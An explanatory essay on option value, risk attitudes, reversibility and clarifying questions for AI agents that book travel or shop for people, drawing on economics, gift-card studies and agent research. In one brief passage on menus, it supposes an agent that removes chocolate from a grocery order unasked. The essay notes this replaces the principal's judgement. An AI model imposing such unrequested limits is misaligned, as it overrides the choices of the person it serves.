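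V(menu) = Σₛ max U(b, s)

Here s is a possible future taste and U(b, s) is the value of item b under that taste. For each taste, the person finds the value of the best item on the menu, then adds up these values.

Suppose a diner is choosing a restaurant for next month, and the possible dishes are soup, fish and curry. The diner could be in any of three equally likely moods. Each mood makes a different dish worth $30 and the other two worth $15. Dividing the sum by three gives the average value of each menu:

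| Menu | Average value |
| --- | --- |
| Any one dish | $20 |
| Any two dishes | $25 |
| All three dishes | $30 |

Suppose a diner values a menu of soup and fish more than a menu of either dish alone. If the diner already knew which mood to expect, the menu with both would be worth only as much as the better dish. Strictly preferring both therefore shows that the diner is uncertain about their future mood.

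A diner's ranking of menus doesn't reveal what the diner is uncertain about, because a different set of possible tastes could produce the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini largely solved this problem in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) by allowing menus to include lotteries, such as a coin toss between fish and curry. If every possible taste obeys expected-utility theory, the diner's ranking of these menus identifies the set of tastes they have in mind.

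Dekel and colleagues also dropped the assumption that a larger menu is never worse. People may want fewer options to avoid temptation, strengthen their position against someone else, or make the menu easier to think about. In the extended formula, a future taste can have a negative weight, which means the person expects to act on it but would now prefer not to.

For example, suppose someone is deciding which snacks to keep at home. In their considered judgement, fruit is worth 10 and chocolate and crisps are worth 4 each. Chocolate would be worth 3 under a craving for sweets, and crisps would be worth 3 under a craving for salt. Both cravings have a weight of −1.

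| Snacks at home | Considered judgement | Subtract for cravings | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fruit and chocolate | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Fruit and crisps | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Fruit, chocolate and crisps | 10 | 6 | 4 |

This person should buy only fruit. Gul and Pesendorfer's earlier model of temptation can't represent the last row, because in that model a combined menu always ranks between the two original menus.

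In these models, the same person picks the menu and then chooses from it. When an agent picks the menu, extra options are valuable only if whoever makes the later choice will have the information to use them. The agent can book the restaurant that serves all three dishes without knowing which mood the principal will be in, and the principal will choose a meal worth $30. If the agent also orders the food in advance without finding out the mood, the meal is worth only $20 on average, however long the menu is.

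Sometimes the principal decides which options the agent can choose from, as when a manager gives an assistant a list of approved hotels. A longer list helps if the assistant will know more than the manager when it's time to book, but hurts if the assistant wants to collect loyalty points at the most expensive hotel. The manager may therefore prefer a short list, and a spending limit on an AI agent has the same purpose. An agent has less reason to limit its principal's options. If the principal hasn't asked for help avoiding chocolate, an agent that removes it from their grocery order is replacing their judgement with its own.

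### Whose attitude to risk?

The break-even premium of 300 × (1 − p) is right for a principal who cares only about averages. A risk-averse principal should pay more, since the changeable ticket turns a gamble into a sure result. Suppose the principal has $300 to spend and, like the recipient of the flea-market lamp, gets satisfaction equal to the square root of their money. Counting the value of the trip, the fixed ticket leaves them with $400 on the right day and $100 on the wrong one. The changeable ticket leaves them with $360 either way. At p = 0.88:

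- Fixed ticket: 0.88 × √400 + 0.12 × √100 = 17.6 + 1.2 = 18.8
- Changeable ticket: √360 ≈ 18.97

This principal should have the changeable ticket. A principal who cares only about the average outcome should have the fixed one, which is worth $64 to them, compared with $60 for the changeable one. Risk aversion raises the break-even probability from about 0.87 to about 0.90.

The flexible option isn't always the safer one, though. If the assistant might not learn the day in time, the principal could lose $240 with the changeable ticket but at most $200 with the fixed one.

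*Risk alignment in agentic AI systems*, a report by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes two views on whether an agent should adopt its principal's attitude to risk. Under the *proxy agent* model, the AI agent represents the user and should copy the user's attitude. Under the *off-the-shelf tool* model, the agent is a tool for achieving good outcomes, and its attitude should be fixed or tightly limited for that purpose. Rethink Priorities warns that reckless agents could expose developers to legal and moral liability, which gives developers their own reason to set limits.

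For a plane ticket, the proxy model seems right. The principal pays the premium and bears the loss if the day is wrong, so a developer has little reason to overrule them. The case for limits is stronger when other people share the risk.

Often the agent doesn't know the principal's attitude to risk. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses the view that one should follow the other person's attitude if it is known and otherwise avoid risk. He objects to applying this view to future generations, a much harder case than a known principal with a travel budget. Buchak (2026) argues that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several people, and derives a general form of principle for both known and unknown attitudes.

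It may also be unclear whom the agent is acting for. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), she argues that a risky choice can look different for one individual than for a large group. If software books 10,000 separate trips, each with p = 0.88, fixed tickets would do better by $4 per trip, or $40,000 in total, and with so many trips the good and bad results would nearly average out. An employer who pays for every trip and gets the benefit should want fixed tickets. But if the trips belong to 10,000 households, each household bears its own loss, and a good total doesn't help the ones that chose the wrong day. A developer who measures only the total would make the software too willing to commit.

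Current models differ in whether they consider the beneficiary at all. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even gamble that paid 10 tokens on average. The tokens had no use outside the experiment. The researchers looked for the sure amount at which each model switched away from the gamble. On their scale, about 9.5 is neutral and lower numbers mean more caution. Results for five of the models were:

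| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Four of the nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did not meaningfully distinguish between themselves and a human, although the prompt asked them to estimate what the person would prefer. Most people are at least somewhat risk-averse, so a risk-neutral agent will tend to buy too little flexibility for them. An agent as cautious as Kimi K3 would buy too much for a large company that can absorb the losses.

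The amount of money also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept about 8 percent less to avoid the gamble. Claude Sonnet 5's discount grew from about 10 to 24 percent. A user who tests an agent with small purchases may therefore find it more cautious with large ones. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. Newer models have also replaced several of those they tested.

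An agent can do better than a default if it has a record of the principal's choices. Ellis and Huang found such records slightly more useful than written instructions. If someone paid extra for refundable rooms on their last six trips, those bookings probably show what premium they will accept.

### How software agents keep choices open

An agent can sometimes keep options open without paying an airline or hotel for flexibility. It can save an email as a draft, put a table on hold, or edit a copy of a document that the user approves before it replaces the original. These steps take the user little more than the time to review them. The order of steps also matters, as it did for the agents that cancelled a flight before looking for a new seat. Developers can also train agents to favour actions that leave options open.

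Another method is to act but prepare to undo the action. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS saves the system's state before a group of steps and records its actions, which a separate "undo agent" can reverse.

Such methods work best on systems the agent controls. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, notes that payments and messages often cannot be literally undone. Only 27 of the 435 works it classified had any mechanism for rolling back changes.

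Even on a computer, an agent's work can become harder to undo as other people build on it. When Waghmare and Sufi restored files from copies saved before an agent's edit, they also erased paragraphs that someone else had added afterwards. Merging the versions saved both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed further attention. The same problem occurred in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. The loss was hard to notice because the database looked exactly as it had before the agent started. An agent that relies on undoing should therefore get its work checked before others start using it.

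Zhai, Li and Wang's *Revisable by Design* (2026) offers a theory of what happens when a user changes a request while the agent is working. It sorts the agent's actions into four classes by how hard they are to reverse.

| Class | Example | Cost if the new request conflicts with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idempotent | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Usually small |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket that allows cancellation for a fee | Unavoidable |
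| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent can't fully meet the new request |

From this they conclude that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". Even a more capable agent can't unsend an email, so the only remedies are to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps. This conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions of the four classes, so it is more a way of organising the problem than a surprising result. In terms of option value, a reversible action keeps the choice open with almost no loss, while a compensable one keeps it open with a loss to the principal only if they change their mind.

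Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio*, the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They argue that a low ratio makes a task harder to revise. But the ratio doesn't measure how often the agent uses each tool, and an agent may well have many hard-to-reverse tools that it seldom uses. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, 115 of 536 tools, or 21 percent, are in the least reversible class, while Anthropic's figure of 0.8 percent is a share of actions. The two studies cover different tools and define irreversibility differently, so this comparison is only rough.

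When a user changes a request, the agent should, under this theory, return to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the change. Suppose an agent has compared flights, booked a hotel in Lyon and reserved a restaurant there, and the user then decides to go to Nice instead. The agent should keep the flight research, cancel both bookings and continue from there. Zhai and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest place to restart if going back further always costs more. However, their procedure reverses everything after that point, even bookings that still suit the new plan, so an agent could sometimes do better by cancelling only the bookings that conflict.

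The tests of the rule used simulated tasks such as planning an event, where each change contradicted something the agent had already arranged. Most of the main results come from DeepSeek-V3, now an old model. Another model scored the results on a scale of 1 to 5.

| What the agent did | Average score | Completed steps thrown away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knew the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
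| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Returned to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Continued with the new request but undid nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignored the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Returning to the earliest conflict worked about as well as starting again and wasted far fewer steps. Going back didn't help when the user had only added a requirement. Agents that continued scored 3.63, and those that went back scored 3.60. With GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, going back was hardly better than continuing for any kind of change. Agents that knew the final request from the start did clearly better than the others, even though the others could cancel or correct what they had done.

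## When does an open choice leave the person worse off?

A gift card for a bookshop can leave someone worse off than a book would, because the card is worth nothing if they never get round to visiting the shop. This loss doesn't arise in Kreps's theory of menus, where an extra option never hurts because the person can ignore it. By that reasoning, the card should be at least as good as any book the shop sells for the same price. Gift cards show how people use the options others leave them, because the giver picks the shop and the recipient picks the item.

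### Gift cards and other presents

In January 2008, Principe and Eisenhauer surveyed 105 students at a state university campus near Niagara Falls about their Christmas presents. The students stated the least money they would accept for each present, ignoring sentimental value, and then looked up what it cost.

| Type of gift | Number | Average price | Average yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific item or service | 437 | $225 | 0.93 |
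| Gift card | 32 | $65 | 0.86 |

The cards lost about twice as much of their price as the specific gifts, although they left more of the choice to the recipient.

That doesn't show that a card is the worse present. Principe and Eisenhauer tested whether each yield was below 1, and both were, but they didn't test whether the two yields differed. With only 32 cards, a few with very low yields could explain the gap. If two had been worthless to their owners, the other 30 would have averaged 0.92.

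The people who gave cards may also have differed from those who gave other presents. Across all the non-cash presents, average yields ranged from 0.76 for presents from girlfriends to 1.02 for presents from the recipients' children, so the cards could look bad because people who were worse at choosing presents gave them. In the survey behind Bankrate's *43% of Americans have at least one unused gift card* (2024), 32 percent said they had given a gift card because they didn't know what else to get, and a specific gift from one of them might have been worth even less than the card.

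There is better evidence that cards are worth less than cash. Offenberg, whose 2007 study Principe and Eisenhauer cite, found that people selling gift cards on eBay accepted 15 percent less than the cards had cost. That is very close to the students' 14 percent loss, although people who sell a card probably like it less than most recipients do. Givers may worry too much that cash seems rude, which is the usual argument for giving a card instead. AP-NORC's December 2025 poll, *Gift cards and cash are viewed as more appropriate holiday gifts*, found that nearly all Americans considered gift cards or cash an acceptable present.

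### Givers pick narrower cards than recipients want

Steffel, Williams and LeBoeuf (2015), in *Overly Specific Gift Giving*, asked 294 students to imagine either giving a close friend a birthday present or receiving one from a close friend. The students chose between a Visa gift card that works in any shop and a gift card for the recipient's favourite clothes shop. Among the givers, 65 percent chose the clothes shop card, compared with 26 percent of the recipients.

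The givers misjudged what their friends would like. In another experiment, givers predicted that a friend would rate the shop card 6.1 out of 7 and the Visa card 5.3. Recipients rated the shop card 5.6 and the Visa card 6.0. Even students who had just said they would rather receive the Visa card still preferred to give a friend the shop card. But givers moved towards the Visa card when they first listed what their friend currently wanted or needed, instead of what the friend was like.

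Steffel and colleagues mostly compared narrow gift cards with broad ones, while Principe and Eisenhauer's Niagara Falls survey compared cards with specific gifts. This difference may explain why the first results seem to favour flexibility and the survey seems to count against it. In a smaller study, Steffel and colleagues did ask about cards and specific gifts, on a scale from 1 for a gift to 7 for a gift card. Givers averaged 2.5 and recipients 3.5, so recipients were keener on cards than givers were but still leaned slightly towards the gift.

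A shop card limits what the recipient can have, like a specific gift, and still leaves them to choose, like cash. But people can spend cash on things they were going to buy anyway. Suppose recipients get 95 cents of value from each dollar they spend on a card, but use only nine cards in ten. The average yield is then 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 cents per dollar given. A specific gift that yields 93 cents is better on average, although the card would be better if everyone used it.

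Twenty weeks after Christmas, Steffel and colleagues also asked 302 adults about a gift card they had given or received. Eighteen percent of recipients hadn't used theirs, but only 3 percent of givers thought the card they gave was still unused. Recipients took longer to spend cards that covered fewer kinds of product, which givers didn't expect.

Even a suggestion may slow people down. Giftly, an online service, let givers suggest an item or place for their gift. It paid the money to the recipient's credit card or PayPal account, so the recipient could spend it on anything. In data on 9,359 Giftly gifts, recipients took an average of 41 days to claim gifts with a suggestion and 33 days to claim those without. The givers decided whether to add a suggestion, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The data also omit gifts that nobody claimed.

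### How much goes unspent

YouGov surveyed 2,373 American adults for Bankrate in August 2024 and found that 43 percent had at least one unused gift card, voucher or store credit. They held an average of $244, but the median was $100, so a minority with large balances pulled up the average.

People may still spend their unused gift cards, so losses are better evidence of harm. At some point, 34 percent of adults had lost money on a card. Twenty percent had let one expire, 17 percent had mislaid one, and 12 percent had held a card for a business that closed. Scripps News' *Why you may want to use that gift card sooner* (2026) describes a woman who saved a $100 restaurant card for an anniversary dinner and found, after nearly six months, that the restaurant had closed permanently.

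People use about 70 percent of restaurant gift cards within six months, according to the data company Paytronix, cited in Fortune (2023). The broadcaster WHYY reports that Starbucks earns about $200 million a year from balances that customers never redeem. A seller can therefore profit when people don't use an option, which is a reason for an agent to be wary when a shop or airline promotes one.

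### A changeable ticket that nobody changes

The assistant booking a trip for Thursday or Friday faces a similar problem. Suppose it buys the changeable ticket, books the Thursday seat, and leaves the principal to switch to Friday if necessary. Let q now be the fraction of the times a change is needed that the principal actually makes it. The principal travels on the right day with probability p + (1 − p)q, so the ticket is worth

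300(p + (1 − p)q) − 240

At p = 0.7, the changeable ticket beats the fixed one only when q is above about 0.44. The chance of learning the right day in time had the same threshold, because failing to learn the day and failing to act on it have the same result. When both failures are possible, the chance of learning the day is multiplied by the chance of acting on it. If the principal learns the day in time in 70 percent of cases and changes the ticket in 60 percent of those, the combined chance is 42 percent. That is below the threshold, so the assistant should buy the fixed ticket.

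The threshold depends on p. The table leaves out asking, because its value doesn't depend on whether the principal is good at changing tickets.

| Probability of Thursday | Best alternative | Lowest q at which the changeable ticket is as good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Stay at home, $0 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | Stay at home, $0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | Fixed ticket, $10 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | Fixed ticket, $40 | 0.67 |
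| 0.85 | Fixed ticket, $55 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | Fixed ticket, $70 | None |

At p = 0.5, the Thursday seat is wrong half the time, and the ticket is worth $240 only if the principal is fairly reliable about changing it when needed. At p = 0.85, they seldom need to change it, so the premium pays off only if they almost never forget.

If principals changed tickets as reliably as diners use restaurant cards (q = 0.7), the changeable ticket would be worth $33 instead of $60 at p = 0.7. q is probably higher for tickets, because someone about to miss a $300 trip has more reason to act than someone with an unused $25 card.

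### Do long menus put people off?

Choosing takes effort, and some psychologists think that too many options make people choose badly or not at all, which they call *choice overload*. The best-known evidence is a 2000 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who set up a tasting table in an upmarket grocery store. More shoppers stopped when the table held 24 jams than when it held 6, but only 3 percent of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30 percent at the small one. In a second experiment, people who picked a chocolate from 30 rated it 5.5 out of 7, while those who picked from 6 rated theirs 6.3.

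Later studies often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. One of them tried to repeat the jam study in a German supermarket and found no overload. The average effect across the experiments was 0.02 standard deviations, practically zero. But the results varied widely, and in some experiments people did much better with more options. Larger menus were more likely to help people who knew the products or already had clear preferences.

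Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analyzed 99 results covering 7,202 people. They found more overload when the options were complex, when the task was difficult, and when people were unsure of their preferences or wanted to spend little effort. After accounting for these conditions, they found a significant overall effect. The two reviews differ on the average effect, but both found that large menus work better for people who know what they want.

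An agent should distinguish its own uncertainty about what the principal wants from the principal's uncertainty. Suppose a manager knows she wants a quiet room near the station, but her assistant doesn't know this. She can easily choose from a list of 30 hotels. If she has never visited the city and doesn't know what she wants, she lacks the knowledge to choose well from that list, so the assistant should narrow it down first.

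More options can also have mixed effects on the same people. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (*Let Me Think About It*, 2025) gave 2,248 people money to keep or donate to charity. People gave about 4 pence more out of £2.50 when they had more charities to choose from. They were more satisfied with their decision, but they also tended to regret it more. Letting them divide the money among several charities raised donations by 23 pence and had no significant effect on regret. Dividing the money meant they didn't have to give up one good cause for another, but a traveller choosing a hotel can't split the choice this way.

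### Second thoughts

Being able to change a decision can make people less happy with it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) had students on a photography course choose which of two of their own prints to keep. Students who could swap prints during the next few days liked theirs less than students whose choice was final. Other students, asked to predict how people would feel, didn't expect this, and people in a related study preferred being able to change their minds. Gilbert and Ebert argue that people come to see the good side of an outcome once they are stuck with it.

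The ticket formula leaves out this drawback. The omission hardly matters there, since arriving on the wrong day ruins the trip however the principal feels about it. The drawback matters more for a sofa or a painting that someone will live with. A long return period may leave the buyer wondering for months whether the other sofa would have been better.

People will also pay to keep options they have little use for. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely had people play a computer game that paid them for clicking inside rooms. In one version, the door to a room vanished if the player stayed away too long. Players spent clicks and money on keeping these doors open even when they had little interest in the rooms, and neither practice nor information about the payoffs stopped them. The last experiment suggested that they disliked losing a door more than they valued flexibility.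 A principal who says "keep that one open too" may therefore be avoiding a loss rather than planning to use the option.

Some people want their options restricted. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, describes a savings account at a bank in the Philippines that locked customers' money away until a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, so the restriction was the only reason to choose it. When the bank offered the account to a random group of customers, 28 percent took it. After a year, the savings of the whole group, including those who declined, had grown much more than those of a comparison group. An agent should take a request for such a restriction seriously, but it shouldn't assume that people want one, since most customers turned the account down.

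### Options that people will use

An agent that leaves a choice open can make the principal more likely to choose by offering few alternatives. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes an experiment on 1.6 million customers of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Each had asked a seller about a product without buying it, and then received a message showing that product alone or with up to three similar ones. Messages with two products led to the most clicks and purchases. Three or four did worse, especially for expensive goods. Purchases measure what is good for the seller, and some shoppers may have been better off buying nothing. But a principal who needs a hotel by Friday is worse off putting off the choice. A short list also works as a question, since the agent can learn something about the principal's tastes from what they pick.

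The agent should also set a sensible default for what happens if the principal does nothing. A principal who forgets about the changeable ticket still travels on Thursday, which is the right day 70 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the ticket has no date until the principal picks one, and lapses if they never do. If they pick the right day in time with probability q, the ticket is worth 300q − 240 dollars, so it beats the fixed ticket only if q is above 0.83. Gift cards also have no default, so someone who forgets about one gets nothing.

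A suggestion differs from a default because nothing happens unless the person acts on it. In Northeastern University's *This holiday season, stop putting too much thought into ‘thoughtful’ gifts*, Steffel recommends giving a flexible card with a suggested use, which shows thought and leaves the recipient free to choose. The Giftly data give some reason to doubt that advice if the aim is to get the money spent soon. Defaults don't always change what people choose, either. In a study by Yeganloo and colleagues, preselecting a charity made no difference to how much participants donated.

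Deadlines can help because people put off even pleasant things. YouGov reports LeBoeuf's view that gift cards without an expiry date create no sense of urgency. In *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences* (2010), Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy gave people pastry shop certificates valid for either three weeks or two months. People with the longer deadline were more confident that they would use the certificate, but only 6 percent did, compared with 31 percent of those who had three weeks. American law requires gift cards to last at least five years, which protects people from losing their money to an early expiry date but gives them little reason to hurry. An agent can avoid this trade-off by combining a short deadline with a good default. If it writes "I'll keep the Thursday seat unless you tell me otherwise by Tuesday noon", a principal who misses the message still has a ticket that is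 probably right.

The principal also has to remember the deadline. Ted Rossman, an analyst at Bankrate, thinks people leave gift cards unspent mainly because they forget about them, according to Digital Transactions' *Americans Have $21 Billion in Unused Gift Card Balances*. In an earlier Bankrate survey, 57 percent of adults had kept a gift card or store credit for more than a year. Suppose a reminder on Tuesday morning raises q from 0.4 to 0.8. At p = 0.7, this raises the value of the changeable ticket from $6 to $42, making it a much better purchase than the fixed ticket instead of a worse one. If the assistant can see the principal's calendar and has permission to change the booking, it can switch the ticket itself, so the principal doesn't have to remember anything.

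## When should the agent ask a question first?

An assistant that asks "Thursday or Friday?" and gets an answer doesn't need a changeable ticket, a deadline or a reminder. But questions take up the principal's time, so a question is worth asking only if at least one possible answer would change what the agent does and the expected benefit of that change outweighs the burden of asking.

### What an answer is worth

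Dong and colleagues write this rule as a formula. Let V(b) be the expected value of the agent's best action given its current beliefs b. If the agent asks a question q and hears the answer y, its beliefs change to b′. The value of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b′) − V(b)

The sum over the possible answers gives the average value of the best action once the agent has heard one. The agent does this calculation for each question it has thought of and subtracts a penalty for asking. If the best result is above zero, it asks that question and then starts again with its new beliefs. Otherwise it acts.

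In the ticket example, the assistant gains $100 if it knows the right day and buys a fixed ticket. What the answer adds depends on what else is on sale:

| Probability of Thursday | Worth of an answer, only fixed tickets on sale | Worth of an answer, changeable ticket also on sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $100 | $40 |
| 0.7 | $90 | $40 |
| 0.8 | $60 | $40 |
| 0.9 | $30 | $30 |
| 0.95 | $15 | $15 |

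From p = 0.7 upwards, the middle column is 300 × (1 − p), which is also the largest premium worth paying for flexibility. The two match because an answer and a changeable ticket prevent the same mistake. If the assistant can buy flexibility for $40, an answer is worth at most the $40 it saves. Likewise, being able to ask makes flexibility less valuable, so if asking costs $20, the assistant should ask and ignore the changeable ticket.

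It can also help to both ask and keep options open, because answers are sometimes wrong. Suppose the principal answers from memory and gets the day right 90 percent of the time. At p = 0.7, with only fixed tickets on sale, the answer is worth $60 instead of $90. If the changeable ticket is also on sale, the assistant should buy a fixed ticket when it hears "Thursday", because Thursday is then 95 percent likely. It should buy the changeable ticket when it hears "Friday", because Friday is then only 79 percent likely. If the right day becomes clear before departure, this plan is worth $77.40 on average. That is $17.40 more than the $60 the changeable ticket is worth without the question.

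A real agent has no table of probabilities to start from. Dong and colleagues had a language model estimate how likely each possible preference was and predict how a user with that preference would answer. The agent could ask only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which kept the number of possible answers small. Across four tasks, including choosing a flight, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

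### Act, ask or do nothing

Computer scientists used this reasoning long before language models. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that they wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

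Horvitz gives each combination of action and wish a value between 0 and 1. For example:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fill in an appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, filling in an appointment has an expected value of 0.2 + 0.8p, asking is worth 0.8, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8p. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.75, and act when p is above 0.75.

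Horvitz calculates these thresholds from the values in the table, so they change with the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on other work, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying, so LookOut should open one only at a higher probability. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so LookOut should act at a lower probability. Asking may also not be the best choice at any probability. If a question were worth only 0.5 in the example, LookOut should switch directly from doing nothing to acting at p = 0.5, where both are worth 0.6.

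LookOut could also keep options open. When it couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose.

Microsoft's design advice still has this structure. *Pattern 10A* recommends setting a level of uncertainty at which the system asks. When the system is more confident than that, designers should consider not interrupting the user, and when its confidence is extremely low, they should consider turning the feature off. Microsoft also warns against endless rounds of clarification.

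### Which question to ask

LookOut had only one thing to ask about, but an agent given a vague request could ask about dozens. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) ranked clarifying questions for posts on technical help sites. In their example, someone wants help with a setting on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. The make of the person's wifi card is unlikely to matter. Asking whether they have one exact version, down to the kernel number, will probably get a "no", which helps very little.

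Rao and Daumé score a question by its *expected value of perfect information*:

EVPI(q) = Σ P(a) U(post + a)

Here a is a possible answer, P(a) is its probability, and U is the usefulness of the post with that answer added. The wifi question scores badly because no answer raises U much. The over-specific question also scores badly, because its useful answer is unlikely. The formula can rank questions, but it can't show whether any is worth asking, because it leaves out the drawbacks of asking and the value of answering the post as it stands.

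The model was trained on about 62,000 posts where someone had asked for clarification and received a reply. It learned to rate each post's own question and reply as useful and those from similar posts as not useful. U therefore measures how much a question resembles the ones people ask, which may differ from how much it helps solve the problem.

Agents probably don't need to find the single best question. When pairs of technical experts each picked the best of ten questions for the same post, their agreement was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other, with an agreement of 0.87.

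### An informative but useless question

When choosing a question, an agent should consider what depends on the answer, not just how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually measured by *entropy*, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Entropy is the same whether the answer would affect an important decision or none at all.

Suppose an assistant is booking a hotel room for a visitor. The visitor has a favourite floor, which is equally likely to be any of the hotel's eight, and being on it is worth $1 to them. There is also a 10 percent chance that they use a wheelchair. An accessible room costs $30 more, and a wheelchair user in a standard room would lose $200 of the room's value.

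| Question | Uncertainty removed | Worth of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which floor would you like? | 3 bits | $0.88 |
| Do you need an accessible room? | 0.47 bits | $17 |

The question about floors removes more than six times as much uncertainty but is worth about a twentieth as much. If all the free rooms were on one floor, the question would still remove 3 bits of uncertainty but would be worth nothing.

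*Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for car buyers that uses entropy to choose its questions. The assistant looks at the cars that meet the buyer's requirements so far and asks about the feature on which they vary most. If 40 percent run on petrol, 35 percent are hybrids and 25 percent are electric, fuel has an entropy of about 1.56 bits, so it is a good candidate for the next question. This method takes little computation and avoids questions about features that all the remaining cars share. However, entropy measures how much the cars vary and doesn't account for what the buyer cares about. If the cars came in twelve colours, the assistant might ask about colour even if the buyer had no colour preference.

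### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system called REVOIR that estimates the value of a question during a conversation. Its name stands for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. In the version that answers ambiguous questions, it works as follows:

1. A language model makes five guesses about what the user means. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
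2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well the draft would serve a user with each of the five intentions. The weighted average of these ratings is the value of answering now.
3. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the reply a user would give under each guess, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and rates that. The average rating, minus the cost of the exchange, is the value of asking.
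4. REVOIR asks the best question if its value is higher than that of answering now, and otherwise gives its answer.

A user might be willing to read 100 words and write 50, so a question within those limits carries no penalty. Beyond them, the penalty rises steadily with length, reaching 1 for a message twice the allowed length.

One of the test questions was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose REVOIR gives the older film a weight of 0.7 and the remake 0.3, a right answer scores 1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" has an expected score of 0.7. Asking which film the user means and then answering correctly scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so REVOIR should ask.

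### When the user can correct a mistake

The calculation changes if the user can reply "no, the remake". Suppose this correction also costs 0.1. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" is then worth

0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97

which beats asking. A question takes up the user's time in every conversation, while a correction does so only when the guess was wrong. In general, if the guess is right with probability p, a question costs c, and correcting a mistake costs k, the agent should guess first when

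(1 − p) × k < c

At p = 0.7, this holds as long as a correction costs less than about 3.3 times as much as a question.

The same formula applies to the tickets. If the airline exchanges fixed tickets for a $50 fee, the user's answer to a question at p = 0.7 is worth $15 instead of $90. This lower value assumes that someone notices the mistake in time. A user sees at once that the agent's reply is about the wrong film, but may leave a ticket for the wrong day unread in their inbox.

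REVOIR adjusted its questioning roughly as it should when the user could correct its answer. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the most generous word limits, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final and 2.6 when the user could correct it. The total number of questions and corrections also fell, from 5.6 to 3.9, though with the tightest limits it rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. A method that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a threshold asked more questions when the user could correct it, 9.9 instead of 3.9.

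### How well REVOIR works

The household test used a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The agent received a request, such as making an omelette for breakfast, but did not know preferences such as "use non-dairy milk". The score was the share of these preferences that the result satisfied.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
| --- | --- |
| REVOIR with examples of users' preferences, user among the examples | 58.8% |
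| REVOIR with examples, new user | 56.0% |
| REVOIR without examples, new user | 49.5% |
| Model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions | 44% |

With examples, REVOIR also asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model, and did about six points better than an agent that always asked. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask as they went. Questions carried almost no penalty in this test, so REVOIR mostly stopped asking because it predicted no further benefit. It still missed more than 40 percent of the preferences. All the methods ran on Llama 3.1 70B, an old model.

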